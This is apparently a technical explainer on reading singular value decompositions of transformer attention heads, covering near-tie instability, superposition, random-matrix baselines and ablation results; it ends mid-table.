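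Removing token frequency from a running model has a less predictable effect. Liu and colleagues reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's reliance on token frequency to 65% of the normal amount, and its accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 87.7% to 89.4%. The change fixed 66 answers and broke 39. Only two of the nine models they tried improved significantly, even with the best-performing setting chosen for each, and strong reductions sharply lowered accuracy in two Qwen models. When reading a component, it is safest to print the corrected list next to the original and leave the model's weights unchanged.

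The top component can be uninformative in image networks too. Davis Brown reported that their top singular direction was systematically less interpretable than the rest. In VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs, it tended to encode a texture, like fur or hair, that is common to many classes. Like the words "the" and "and", such a texture appears in too many cases to help much in telling them apart. Singular value alone therefore cannot show whether a component is readable, even at the top of the ranking. A cutoff based on it would keep the list of commas and articles and could discard a weaker component with a clear theme.

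## Why lower components blend unrelated ideas

Correcting for token frequency can clean up the strongest component's list, but many lists further down the ranking have a different problem: they mix words from unrelated subjects. Some of this mixing comes from the mathematics of the decomposition. Two components with nearly equal singular values can blend into each other, and a head that handles more features than it has components must fit several features into one component.

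### Ties between singular values

In the four-word example, the head wrote along v₁ = (1, 0) with strength 3 and along v₂ = (0, 1) with strength 1. Suppose both strengths are 3 instead. The decomposition is then no longer unique. One can replace the write directions with

v₁′ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and v₂′ = (v₁ − v₂)/√2,

which lie at 45 degrees to the old ones, and replace the read directions u₁ and u₂ in the same way. For any input x, the new components together write

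3(x·u₁′)v₁′ + 3(x·u₂′)v₂′ = 3(x·u₁)v₁ + 3(x·u₂)v₂,

because the cross terms cancel. The head behaves exactly as before, but the word lists change.

| Token | Score on v₁ | Score on v₂ | Score on v₁′ | Score on v₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.566 |
| flame | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.707 | 0.424 |
| judge | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.707 | −0.424 |
| court | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.707 | −0.566 |

All four words score equally on v₁′, so its list has no subject, while v₂′ contrasts fire with court. A rotation can set any two subjects against each other, so this contrast need not be a meaningful opposition like the fire and ice that Millidge and Black found in one component. The matrix fixes only the plane that contains the two vectors, so software may return the clean pair, the blended pair or any pair in between.

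Trained weights almost never contain an exact tie, but a near tie has a similar effect if something disturbs the matrix slightly. The disturbance could be rounding error, or the randomness in training that leaves two runs with slightly different weights. Take two components with singular values σᵢ and σⱼ, and write the matrix in terms of their own read and write directions. It has σᵢ and σⱼ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Putting a small number ε in both off-diagonal places turns the two components by an angle θ, where

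tan 2θ = 2ε / (σᵢ − σⱼ).

For ε = 0.1, components with singular values 3.0 and 2.9 turn by about 32 degrees, while components with values 10 and 6 turn by about 1.4 degrees. If the two off-diagonal numbers in the disturbance have opposite signs, the angle depends on the sum of the singular values rather than their difference, so the close pair turns by only about 1 degree.

A turn of 32 degrees can put an unrelated word at the top of a component's list. In the example, the first component would still rank the original words sensibly, with scores of 0.82 for fire, 0.79 for flame, 0.59 for judge and 0.56 for court. But suppose the vocabulary also has "lawsuit", with the longer vector (0.1, 1.5). The turn raises its score from 0.1 to 0.87, which places it above "fire".

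### How far a component can turn

Davis and Kahan proved a general limit in 1970 for eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning. Wedin extended it to singular vectors in 1972, and *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) treats the two results as one theorem. In the plain reading that *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives, the possible error grows in proportion to the disturbance and shrinks in proportion to the gap. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, derived a version that needs only the gaps in the undisturbed matrix. For a single component j, it is

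sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖ / min(σⱼ₋₁² − σⱼ², σⱼ² − σⱼ₊₁²).

Here E is the disturbance and ‖E‖ is its largest singular value. For the pair with values 10 and 6 and a disturbance of 0.1, the formula allows at most 3.6 degrees, more than twice the actual 1.4. For the pair with values 3.0 and 2.9, the right-hand side is about 2.1, which guarantees nothing because no sine exceeds 1. A small gap therefore permits blending but doesn't prove that any has happened.

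The classical limit also allows for the worst possible disturbance. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (2013) shows that much tighter limits hold when the disturbance is random and the original matrix has low rank. An OV matrix in GPT-2 medium has rank 64 out of a possible 1,024, so random errors probably turn its components less than the classical limit allows.

Yu and colleagues also cover groups of neighboring components, for which only the gaps between members of the group and components outside it matter. If the singular values are 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, the first two components may be unreliable individually even though the plane they span is reliable. When two neighboring components have mixed lists and nearly equal singular values, a reader can treat them as a single two-dimensional component.

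### The exchange under the original post

A commenter on Millidge and Black's post pointed out that close singular values make the vectors unstable, and that nearly all the values in the post's plot looked like either about 10 or about 0, so most of the components would be blends. Millidge and Black agreed that close values cause instability but said the plot was misleading. It included the values beyond the 64th, and the drop to almost zero dominated the logarithmic scale. They replotted the first 64 values and reported a roughly exponential decline to about 0.6, with no value very close to its neighbors. They therefore doubted that instability was the main cause of their results.

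Their reply relies on the spacing of the singular values on a logarithmic scale, but the rotation depends on the plain differences between them. This matters most for the lowest-ranked components. Suppose, for illustration, that the values fall exponentially from 10 to 0.6 over 64 components. Both endpoints are assumed, not measured from a particular head. Each value is then about 4.4% below the one before it, so the gaps shrink along with the values.

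| Components | Singular values | Gap | Turn for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10.00 and 9.56 | 0.437 | 1.3° |
| 30 and 31 | 2.74 and 2.62 | 0.120 | 4.7° |
| 63 and 64 | 0.63 and 0.60 | 0.027 | 18° |

The last gap is about 16 times smaller than the first, although all the gaps look equal on a logarithmic plot. With a disturbance of 0.01, the formula from Yu and colleagues gives no guarantee from component 36 onwards. That point is near where readers see the lists degrade, but this is not evidence of a common cause, because a different disturbance would move the point.

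Errors spread evenly over the whole matrix don't shrink in proportion to each component's singular value, so they affect the lower components more, and logarithmic spacing is the wrong measure for them. Rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic would be about a millionth here, which would rotate even the last pair by only about two thousandths of a degree. In a spectrum like this one, only a much larger disturbance, such as noise from training, could blend the components visibly.

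Real spectra are less regular than an exponential curve, so some neighboring singular values will be closer than the table suggests, though training seems to push the closest ones apart. *From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) derives equations for how singular values change during training, in which the squared values repel each other. It reports quantitative agreement between these predictions and tests on transformers and MLPs. Repulsion makes near ties rarer than they would be among independent values, but the gaps at the bottom can still be narrower than those at the top.

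### Features that are not at right angles

Components can blend features even when their singular values are far apart. Suppose a head reads two features along directions at right angles and writes them along w₁ and w₂, which are 60 degrees apart. If both have strength s, the stronger singular component writes along w₁ + w₂ with a singular value of 1.22s, and the weaker one writes along w₁ − w₂ with 0.71s. Because these values are well separated, every computer will return the same two blends. Getting the same component each time is therefore not evidence that it represents a single feature.

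If the strengths are 3 and 1 instead, v₁ is within 3 degrees of w₁. But v₂ must be at right angles to v₁, so it is 33 degrees from w₂. Nearly all of the distortion on the write side is therefore in the weaker feature.

With many features, this distortion builds up. A head in GPT-2 medium can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. If a feature points in a random direction within that subspace, the 40 strongest components account on average for 40/64, or 62.5%, of its squared length. Even if one of the other 24 components captured all of the remaining 37.5%, its cosine with the feature would be only about 0.61. The features that a head handles are probably not random directions, and a model that placed them at right angles to each other would avoid the problem.

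An attention head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 components, so it can give at most 64 features a component each. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, gives some idea of how many features a model might have. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) uses dictionaries of 24,576 directions as a stand-in for the features of GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. This isn't a count of real features, because the dictionary's designers choose its size, and a single head needs only some of them. But if a head handles more than 64 overlapping features, some of its components must combine several.

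A component that combines several features can still be readable. In a reply to a commenter, Millidge and Black suggested that if a model stores similar features close together, a component may represent a useful average of them. For example, averaging the features for several dog breeds would give a clear list about dogs, while mixing in tax law would make the result look like noise.

Some stray words on a list may have no function. A 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread note on weight superposition examines the path from the token "IN" through the residual stream to the output scores. The largest weight on this path promotes the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight can therefore only make predictions worse, and according to the note, this is a sign that useful weights overlap. The example doesn't come from an attention head's word list, but overlap could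 put words on such a list in the same way.

### A toy model with known features

The true features of a real model are unknown, so nobody can directly check whether the components match them. Franco and colleagues built a small model with known features, which made this check possible. They studied the QK matrix, where u is the read direction for the position that attends and v is the read direction for the position that receives attention.

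Each token in their model is a sum of features, and each feature has a learned vector and a strength that is often zero. The model trains on two tasks at once. The first is to recover the feature strengths from the token vector, which penalizes overlap between features. The second is to make an attention head give more attention to a token pair when each token contains one feature from a chosen pair. The researchers set how strongly each pair of features should raise the attention score.

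Without the attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. A single direction can therefore represent two features, one for each sign.

The researchers then trained a head to respond to one pair of features. Its QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose read directions matched the two features. Those two features also moved to right angles with all the others. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs of decreasing importance. All 20 pairs matched components, and the singular values reflected the pairs' importance.

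The most important pairs aligned first. In a run with four pairs, the first read direction reached its final position around step 1,500 of 10,000. The second kept shifting until about step 4,000, after which its feature moved abruptly to a right angle with the first feature. The result held for different numbers of features, head sizes and random seeds. It failed when each feature appeared in less than about 4% of tokens, because the head received too few examples of each pair. A rare topic in a real model might lack its own component for the same reason.

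### What the theorems cover

Their Theorem 1 covers a head that responds to a single pair of features, x₁ at the attending position and y₁ at the other. Let X be the matrix whose columns are all the features that can appear at the attending position, and let Σ_X = XXᵀ. Define Σ_Y in the same way for the other position. After training, the QK matrix has one component, with

u₁ ∝ Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and v₁ ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹y₁.

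Multiplying by Σ_X⁻¹, a form of whitening, turns the read direction away from directions where other features are concentrated. For example, suppose the features are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives u₁ = (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees away from x₁ but perpendicular to x₂, so the head can detect x₁ without interference from x₂. The component differs from the feature, but multiplying it by Σ_X recovers the feature's direction.

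If the features spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and u₁ points exactly along x₁. The proof shows that only one QK matrix reproduces the target attention on every input. But the target comes from a matrix that Franco and colleagues built from whitened features, so the proof doesn't show that other targets would give the same components.

Theorem 2 covers features that spread almost evenly, where a deviation of zero means a perfectly even spread. If the deviation is the same at both positions, the theorem gives a limit only up to a deviation of about 0.21. Measured deviations in GPT-2 small range from 10 to 55, depending on the layer, so the theorem gives no limit for features this uneven.

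In an experiment covering that range, they fixed 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched them along a random direction to produce deviations of up to 50, and trained only the head. Even near the top of the range, the average cosine between a feature and its best-matching read direction stayed above 0.75. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measure takes the best of ten matches, and a random direction in ten dimensions has an average best match of about 0.61. The features the head had to detect were also at right angles to each other before the stretching. Undoing the whitening improved the match significantly, as Theorem 1 predicts.

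Theorem 3 analyzes the features' movement with the QK matrix fixed, one feature pair already aligned, and a penalty for overlap. If a second pair can move to a right angle to the first without making the attention less accurate, the best solution puts it there. This matches the movement in the four-pair run, though the proof covers only two pairs.

### When features outnumber components

In a preliminary experiment in their paper's appendix, Franco and colleagues limited a head to 5 components and trained it on 5 to 10 feature pairs, then repeated the experiment with 10 components and 10 to 20 pairs. The most important pairs each had their own component. The least important pairs mostly shared the component with the smallest singular value, where the head couldn't distinguish them and could match a feature from one pair with a feature from another. If the pattern held exactly with 10 pairs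 and 5 components, four pairs would have their own components and six would share the last.

This is what we would expect if importance determined which features get a clean component. But the crowding in the toy model is mostly in the last component, while readers of real word lists describe a gradual decline in readability that starts around the middle of the ranking. Real features differ in frequency as well as importance, and they overlap with features that other heads use. Either could spread the mixing over more components, but the single-head toy model doesn't test this.

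The theorems and experiments also concern QK matrices, while the word lists come from OV matrices. Training shapes the directions an OV matrix writes in according to how all the later layers use them. The orthogonality limit applies to both kinds of matrix, but no result in the paper establishes that OV components align with features. Franco and colleagues found that heads in GPT-2 and Pythia often rely on only a few QK components at a time, which is consistent with QK components aligning with features but doesn't identify any feature.

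### Checking that a component is stable

The interpretability library TransformerLens includes a tool for extracting singular vectors, *SVDInterpreter*. According to its manual page, numerical instability can make results inconsistent across devices, and the library's default settings don't reproduce Millidge and Black's results very well.

Some differences between devices are harmless, such as a flipped sign. The empty directions beyond component 64 have effectively tied singular values, so they can come out differently every time. If one of the first 64 components changes theme, the likely cause is a near tie or low-precision weights.

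The treatment of layer normalization is a likely source of the mismatch with the original results. This step multiplies each coordinate of the residual stream by a learned weight before the head reads it. Software can fold these weights into the head's matrix, which leaves the model's output unchanged but changes the decomposition. In the example above, fire has strength 3 and court has strength 1. If each read direction lies along one coordinate and the learned weights are 0.5 for fire and 2 for court, folding changes the strengths to 1.5 and 2, so court becomes component 1. When the read directions don't lie along the coordinates, folding changes the directions too.

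Folding the last layer normalization into the unembedding also changes the word lists, even if v stays the same. A tutorial for Tuned Lens, a package that decodes intermediate predictions, turns folding off because the package applies the normalization itself. The folded and unfolded versions are both valid descriptions of the model, and a theme that appears in both is less likely to be an artifact of preprocessing.

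To compare two versions of a head, a reader can take the absolute value of the dot product between each write direction in one and each write direction in the other. A value near 1 means that the component appears in both versions, perhaps at a different rank. If a component has no close match, the reader can compare the spans of a few neighboring components instead. If the columns of V are the group's write directions in one version and the columns of V̂ are those in the other, the singular values of V̂ᵀV are the cosines of the angles between the two spans. If all of them are near 1, the group is stable and only the directions within it have turned.

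The same comparison works across checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) tracked GPT-2 and LLaMA models and found that the relative shape of the singular value spectrum settled much earlier than the weights did. A stable spectrum therefore doesn't show that the directions have settled.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares directions between neighboring weight matrices rather than between checkpoints. It focuses on the top-ranked singular vectors because they typically showed the most structure.

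A lower component that changes late in training may still be learning rather than unstable. *Small Singular Values Matter* found that in Pythia, some singular vectors with small singular values began to overlap with the model's activations only in the later stages of training. That result concerns MLP matrices, but it suggests testing for instability by comparing checkpoints close to the end of training, when learning is a less likely explanation for a large change.

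### Rotating components into readable ones

If a group of components has a stable span but unreadable lists, a reader can look for better directions within the span. Statisticians have long used varimax for this, a method Kaiser published in 1958. Applied to word scores, it finds the rotation that maximizes the variance of the squared scores on each list, summed over the lists, so that a few words score high and the rest score near zero. For the blended fire and court lists, this sum is about 0.005. Varimax rotates them back by 45 degrees, which restores the original lists and raises the sum to 0.25.

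*Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) notes a long controversy over what varimax rotations mean. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) argues that varimax can recover real underlying factors. The main condition is that the factors are heavy-tailed, with most values near zero and a few large ones. A direction for fire could meet this condition, because few of GPT-2's tokens relate to fire.

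The recovery also needs enough data. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sufficient sample size that includes a term proportional to the square of the number of dimensions rotated. This term is 256 times smaller when rotating four neighboring components than when rotating all 64. The result assumes independent samples, and vocabulary tokens are not independent, so it is only a rough guide here.

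When the singular values differ, rotating the write directions while keeping the head's action the same leaves the read directions no longer at right angles. Varimax also favors rotations that give concentrated lists, and it will produce some even from a random span. A clearer list after rotation therefore needs to be compared with lists from random directions put through the same procedure.

Rotating the components can't remove the orthogonality limit either. If two features are 60 degrees apart, the closest pair of perpendicular directions misses each feature by 15 degrees. And if several features share one component, as in the toy head with too few components, no rotation can give each feature its own direction.

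## Comparing trained weights with random matrices

Training may not have shaped a component even if it comes out the same on every computer and at every late checkpoint. A model's weights start as random numbers, and a random matrix also has singular components, ranked from strong to weak. Probability theory closely predicts the spectrum of a random matrix, so researchers compare a trained matrix's spectrum with that prediction to find out which components training shaped.

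### The spectrum of pure noise

Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, and fill it with independent random numbers that have mean zero and variance σ². The Marchenko-Pastur law, published in 1967, describes its singular values when m and n are large. Nearly all of them lie between two edges,

ν_min = σ√n (1 − √(m/n)) and ν_max = σ√n (1 + √(m/n)),

and between the edges the density of singular values at ν is

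P(ν) = √((ν_max² − ν²)(ν² − ν_min²)) / (π m σ² ν).

The singular values of an n × n random matrix whose entries have variance 1/n range from about 0 to 2 and are densest near 0. Their median is about 0.81, so the strongest component is about two and a half times as strong as the middle one even before training. A component's high rank by strength is therefore no evidence that it was learned.

The range of singular values expected from a random matrix depends strongly on its shape. GPT-2 medium's MLP input matrices measure 1,024 by 4,096, and a random matrix of that size, scaled so that σ√n = 1, would have singular values between 0.5 and 1.5. A value of 0.3 would therefore differ from the random range as clearly as a value of 2. A square matrix can't have singular values below the random range, because that range starts at zero.

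### When a signal shows above the noise

Suppose training adds one useful component to a square matrix of noise:

Y = θ a bᵀ + Z.

Here a and b are unit vectors giving the signal's read and write directions, θ is the signal's strength, and the entries of Z have variance 1/n. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves that a signal of this kind moves the largest singular value only if its strength exceeds a critical threshold, which is 1 for the square matrix.

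This number comes from a short calculation. Any singular value s of Y above the noise satisfies g(s) = 1/θ, where g(s) is the average of s/(s² − ν²) over the noise's singular values ν. For the square matrix, this average is (s − √(s² − 4))/2, which equals 1 at the edge, s = 2, and falls as s grows. The equation therefore has a solution only when θ is at least 1, and the solution is s = θ + 1/θ.

Above the threshold, the squared overlap between the component's write direction and b is 1 − 1/θ², as is the squared overlap between its read direction and a. Below the threshold, both overlaps are zero in the limit of large matrices.

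| Signal strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the signal | Angle to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 | 90° |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 | 65° |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 42° |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 30° |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 19° |

Leftover noise is another cause of unreadable lists, besides token frequency and blending. At θ = 1.1, 83% of the write direction's squared length is noise, so even if b pointed exactly at words for fire, the component's list would probably contain mostly unrelated tokens.

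A signal below the threshold is still in the matrix. With θ = 0.9, an input along a produces 0.9 units of output along b, mixed with noise. But the decomposition spreads that signal over many components, none of which points noticeably towards it, so the head can do something useful that no single word list shows.

A component can also stand above the noise and still be too contaminated to be worth keeping. Gavish and Donoho worked out the best place to cut in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013). Their aim was to recover the signal with the smallest squared error. In the one-signal case, dropping the component leaves an error of θ², and keeping it leaves

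s² + θ² − 2sθ(1 − 1/θ²).

Keeping it is better only if s is less than 2θ − 2/θ. Since s = θ + 1/θ, θ must exceed √3, so the singular value s must exceed 4/√3, or about 2.31. At that threshold, two thirds of the squared length of each direction is signal. They also showed that the popular practice of setting the cutoff near the largest singular value that noise produces is never the best choice in large matrices.

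For other shapes, with β = m/n, the cut-off in units of σ√n is

λ(β) = √(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1))).

For a 1,024-by-64 matrix, the threshold that minimizes squared error is about 1.53, while the singular values of the noise extend up to about 1.25. None of these numbers is a cut-off for readability, because squared error is calculated without reference to words. They are also valid only if the noise is independent of the signal and has the same variance everywhere, which may not be true of trained weights.

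### A baseline for the OV matrix

The Marchenko-Pastur law doesn't apply directly to a head's OV matrix, because the OV matrix is a product of two matrices. In GPT-2 medium, these factors are 1,024 × 64 and 64 × 1,024. If both are random and scaled so that their singular values center on 1, each factor's singular values lie between 0.75 and 1.25, since √(64/1,024) = 0.25.

The product's largest singular value is at most 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56, and its smallest nonzero one is at least 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, so the 64 nonzero values differ by a factor of at most about 2.8. If the two matrices are independent, the range is narrower, from about 0.66 to 1.37, a factor of about 2.1.

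An ordinary square random matrix is a misleading baseline for this random product. A square noise matrix with the same entry variance has an upper edge of 0.5, and all 64 of the product's components lie above it. A reader who used that baseline would conclude that training had shaped every component of an untrained head.

A baseline for any other matrix in the model must also be computed the way the model computes that matrix. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* shows, for example, that the matrix of attention weights between positions departs from the Marchenko-Pastur law even in a random model.

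Millidge and Black's plot suggests that the singular values of OV matrices in GPT-2 medium are more widely spread than random matrices would produce. If the values of about 10 and 0.6 read from the plot belong to the same head, its strongest component is about 17 times as strong as its weakest, far above the ratio of 2.8 for random factor matrices.

The ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. It shows that the head as a whole has departed from randomness, but not which components did. Identifying those components requires an estimate of how large the singular values would be by chance. The best source for this estimate is the model's own starting weights, if the developers have released them. Otherwise, a reader can shuffle the entries of each factor separately, multiply the shuffled factors and compute the spectrum, repeating this until the range of chance values is clear. Shuffling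 keeps the current size of the weights but destroys their arrangement.

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished blog post, makes this comparison for the QK matrices of individual heads. It simulates the product of two random matrices of GPT-2 small's size and finds that the upper edge of the spectrum extends beyond that of a single random matrix. Most trained heads have spectra close to the simulated one. Their largest squared singular value is typically about four times the smallest, so the singular values differ by a factor of only about 2, compared with up to 3.3 for random factors of that size.

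The exceptions are mainly in the earliest layers, where some heads have one or two components far stronger than the rest. The post summarizes each head with the participation ratio, (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, where the sums run over all of the head's components. The ratio is 64 if all 64 components are equally strong and 1 if a single component has all the strength. Independent random factors would give about 55 in GPT-2 small. Most of GPT-2's heads are near the random prediction, while larger models have lower ratios, so the strength of each head is concentrated in fewer components.

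In some larger models, including GPT-2 medium, the gap between the strongest and weakest QK components is much wider. The most extreme ratios of squared singular values reach the millions, so the weakest component is at least a thousand times weaker than the strongest. The post does not establish whether these weak components are numerical artifacts, dead directions or something the model learned. Its numbers need checking before use, because the text and the caption are inconsistent about which of the two example heads looks random, and a passage about GPT-2 refers to layer 18, although the post's main example is the 12-layer version.

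### Where training changes the spectrum

The most thorough comparison covers whole-layer matrices, which contain the weights of all the heads in a layer. *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examines Llama-8B and BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The later version, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *Small Singular Values Matter*, adds Pythia-410M.

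Among the attention matrices, query matrices differed most from random matrices and attention-output matrices differed least. In BERT and Llama, singular values of 2.5 are common in query matrices, but those of attention-output matrices rarely exceed 2.5. A random square matrix on the same scale has singular values only up to 2. BERT's key matrices also differed clearly from random matrices, while the singular values of its value matrices stayed close to the random spectrum.

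Some departures from the random-matrix prediction can result from regularization, which keeps weights small during training, rather than from something the model learned about language. Staats and colleagues attribute the shape of Llama's attention-output spectrum mainly to regularization. It can change the noise itself, so a band based on the starting weights may no longer fit.

They tested the singular vectors as well as the singular values. In a random matrix, the n entries of a singular vector follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. For each vector, they measured the largest gap between the actual and expected cumulative distributions of its entries and compared it with the gaps for simulated random vectors. They then averaged the resulting p-values over 15 neighboring components.

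In BERT, the strongest components of the query and attention-output matrices failed this test of randomness, as did the weakest components of the MLP input matrix. In the attention-output matrix of one Llama layer, both the strongest and the weakest components failed. A matrix that looks mostly random can therefore still contain learned components among its strongest or weakest.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test depends only on the sizes of the entries, not their positions. A direction that points exactly at words for fire could have entries that follow a bell curve, and it would pass as random.

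Staats and colleagues also ran real text through the model, recorded the vectors x that enter a matrix, and averaged xxᵀ over many tokens to get the activation covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors are the axes along which the inputs vary. For each component, they then computed the largest dot product between its read direction and any of these axes. For a random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions, this value would be only about 0.1.

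The overlap was large mostly where the spectrum departed from the random prediction. In BERT's MLP input matrix, it was large at both ends of the spectrum and small inside the random band. The key and query matrices also had substantial overlap, but the value and attention-output matrices had little. Results varied with depth and model. In layer 5 of Llama, the weakest components overlapped with the input axes in every type of matrix except attention-output. In layer 15 of Pythia, even the attention-output matrix had some overlap in its strongest components.

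This supports the claim that training shaped these components, because the random-matrix comparison did not use the text. But an axis along which inputs vary is not necessarily a feature. Like singular components, these axes are at right angles by construction, so they can also blend features.

### Learning by making a component weaker

Staats and colleagues use the shape of the matrix to explain why training leaves information in the weakest components. In a non-square random matrix, all the singular values start well above zero. Training can then push one of them down, which reduces the matrix's response to inputs along that direction compared with all others. In a square matrix, many values are near zero from the start, so another small one doesn't stand out. *Small Singular Values Matter* also gives a simplified mathematical model of how weak components can carry more information than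 stronger ones.

By this reasoning, weak components could be especially informative in single heads. An OV matrix is 1,024 by 1,024, but its two factors are far from square, so the 64 nonzero singular values of a random head lie in a band well away from zero. A trained value far below this band is as unusual as one far above it. A lower-ranked component might therefore be one that training actively weakened, for example to keep the head from copying a common but unhelpful part of its input. Neither version of the work tests this on individual heads.

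The attention-output matrices are nearly random, yet readers found clear themes in the word lists from the late layers of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Pythia. This is puzzling because a head's write directions lie in the subspace that its output weights span. If those weights were pure noise, the word lists should look like noise too.

Part of the answer may be that a few learned components are enough to produce the published examples. Training could also rotate all of a head's write directions together, from meaningless directions to ones that promote related words, without changing any singular value. A head with a perfectly random spectrum could therefore have readable lists. A separate test, which compares its lists with lists from random directions, shows whether they are better than chance.

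### Removing a tenth of the spectrum at a time

To test whether the departures affect the model's predictions, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia by size into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, such as the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens.

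Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did great damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank steadily as the removed values got smaller, but even the smaller values contributed. In the attention-output matrices, only a few singular values had much effect. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a group from the middle.

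The value and output results are the most relevant to the OV matrix, and they give no sign that the weakest components are unusually important there. They don't settle the question for a single head, because a whole-layer value matrix combines the weights of 16 heads. One of its components can spread over several heads and need not match a component of any of them. Each test also removed about a hundred components per layer at once, which can show that a group matters but not which components in it do. Finding that out would require removing them one by one.

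### Small components and fine-tuning

In a 2022 paper on model compression, Hsu and colleagues found that removing weak components hurt performance, while others reported that it could help. Staats and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, explained the difference. They tested this with BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by removing one tenth of the spectrum from every matrix except the embeddings.

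Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the model's final accuracy within the normal variation between training runs, but removing them after fine-tuning made accuracy fall sharply. After fine-tuning, the smallest tenth could be the third most influential of the ten groups. Removing the largest tenth reduced accuracy to near chance.

They conclude that fine-tuning relies on the weak components, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate that effect. Removing components before fine-tuning lets the model repair the damage during training, which it can't do if they are removed afterwards. The weak components could therefore have mattered even before fine-tuning. In Pythia's MLP matrices, the smallest tenth did matter without any fine-tuning.

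*SMoA* (2026), a paper on efficient fine-tuning of large models, interprets the same work more cautiously, concluding that the components with the smallest singular values cannot in general be treated as pure noise. It also notes that trained matrices have few singular values near zero, but this alone does not show that those components carry information, because random matrices have few exact zeros too.

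### Why deleting weak components can help

The best-known evidence that removing weaker components can help comes from *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023). Its method, LASER, deletes all but the strongest components of one weight matrix in one layer, without retraining. A search over matrix types, layers and amounts of deletion finds the change that helps most on a given task.

On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a reduction in a single layer raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1%. As the deletion grew, the model gained correct answers without losing any, which makes a random reshuffling of right and wrong answers unlikely. The model also became more consistent across rewordings of questions it had already answered correctly. Most of the newly correct answers involved facts that appear less often in the training data.

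The gains came mainly from the MLP matrices of later layers, but the same deletion did harm in earlier layers. Attention matrices could lose many components without much damage, but the improvements were small. The result gives little reason to think that a typical attention head would work better without its weak components.

Sharma and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only the weak components. The model then produced either very common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue. They describe this as noise that interferes with the correct answer. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) attributes the common words to simple word-pair statistics. For example, the model has learned to expect a generic continuation after "in", and this can outweigh the answer that the context supports.

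On either account, the weak components affect the output, and common words suggest that training shaped them. They are unhelpful for one kind of question but seem slightly useful for ordinary text, since perplexity on the training data rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after the reduction in the MLP input matrix and to 4.9 after the reduction in the output matrix.

Staats and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by noting that Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before removing components, while Sharma and colleagues did no fine-tuning. They add that alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, can lower scores on reasoning tasks, so removing weak components might raise the scores by undoing some of it. Alignment can't explain the GPT-J result, because that experiment used the pretrained model. A simpler explanation fits that result better,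 which is that one group measured perplexity or accuracy after removing components from many matrices at once, while the other searched for the single matrix where removal helped most.

### Components inside the random band

A model can still use a component that matches the random prediction. Staats and colleagues showed this with small networks that sort photographs into ten classes. In one network, they froze the first two layers at their random starting values and trained only the rest. That network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing.

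They then removed singular values from those two layers until 80% of their total was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50% accuracy, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance. Its frozen layers contained nothing learned, but its later layers had adapted to the particular random directions in those layers and depended on many of them.

If an attention head's output weights stay close to their random initial values, later layers might still learn to respond to one of the head's random output directions. Removing the component that writes in that direction would then change what the model does. The component's word list would still look like noise, because training never moved the direction towards any group of words.

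## Components that output words do not describe

A component whose word list looks like noise may help decide where a head attends, or write information that only later layers use, rather than promote words.

### QK components match positions

Millidge and Black had little success decoding QK components into words. They suspected that attention often depends on grammar rather than topic. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, regardless of what the current token is.

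A simple matching rule, such as attending to earlier copies of the current word, can produce meaningless lists. In the four-word vocabulary, the simplest QK matrix for this rule is the identity matrix, which scores each pair of positions by the dot product of their word vectors. Its two singular values are equal, so the software may return components at 45 degrees to the fire and court directions.

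| Pair of words | Score from component 1 | Score from component 2 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
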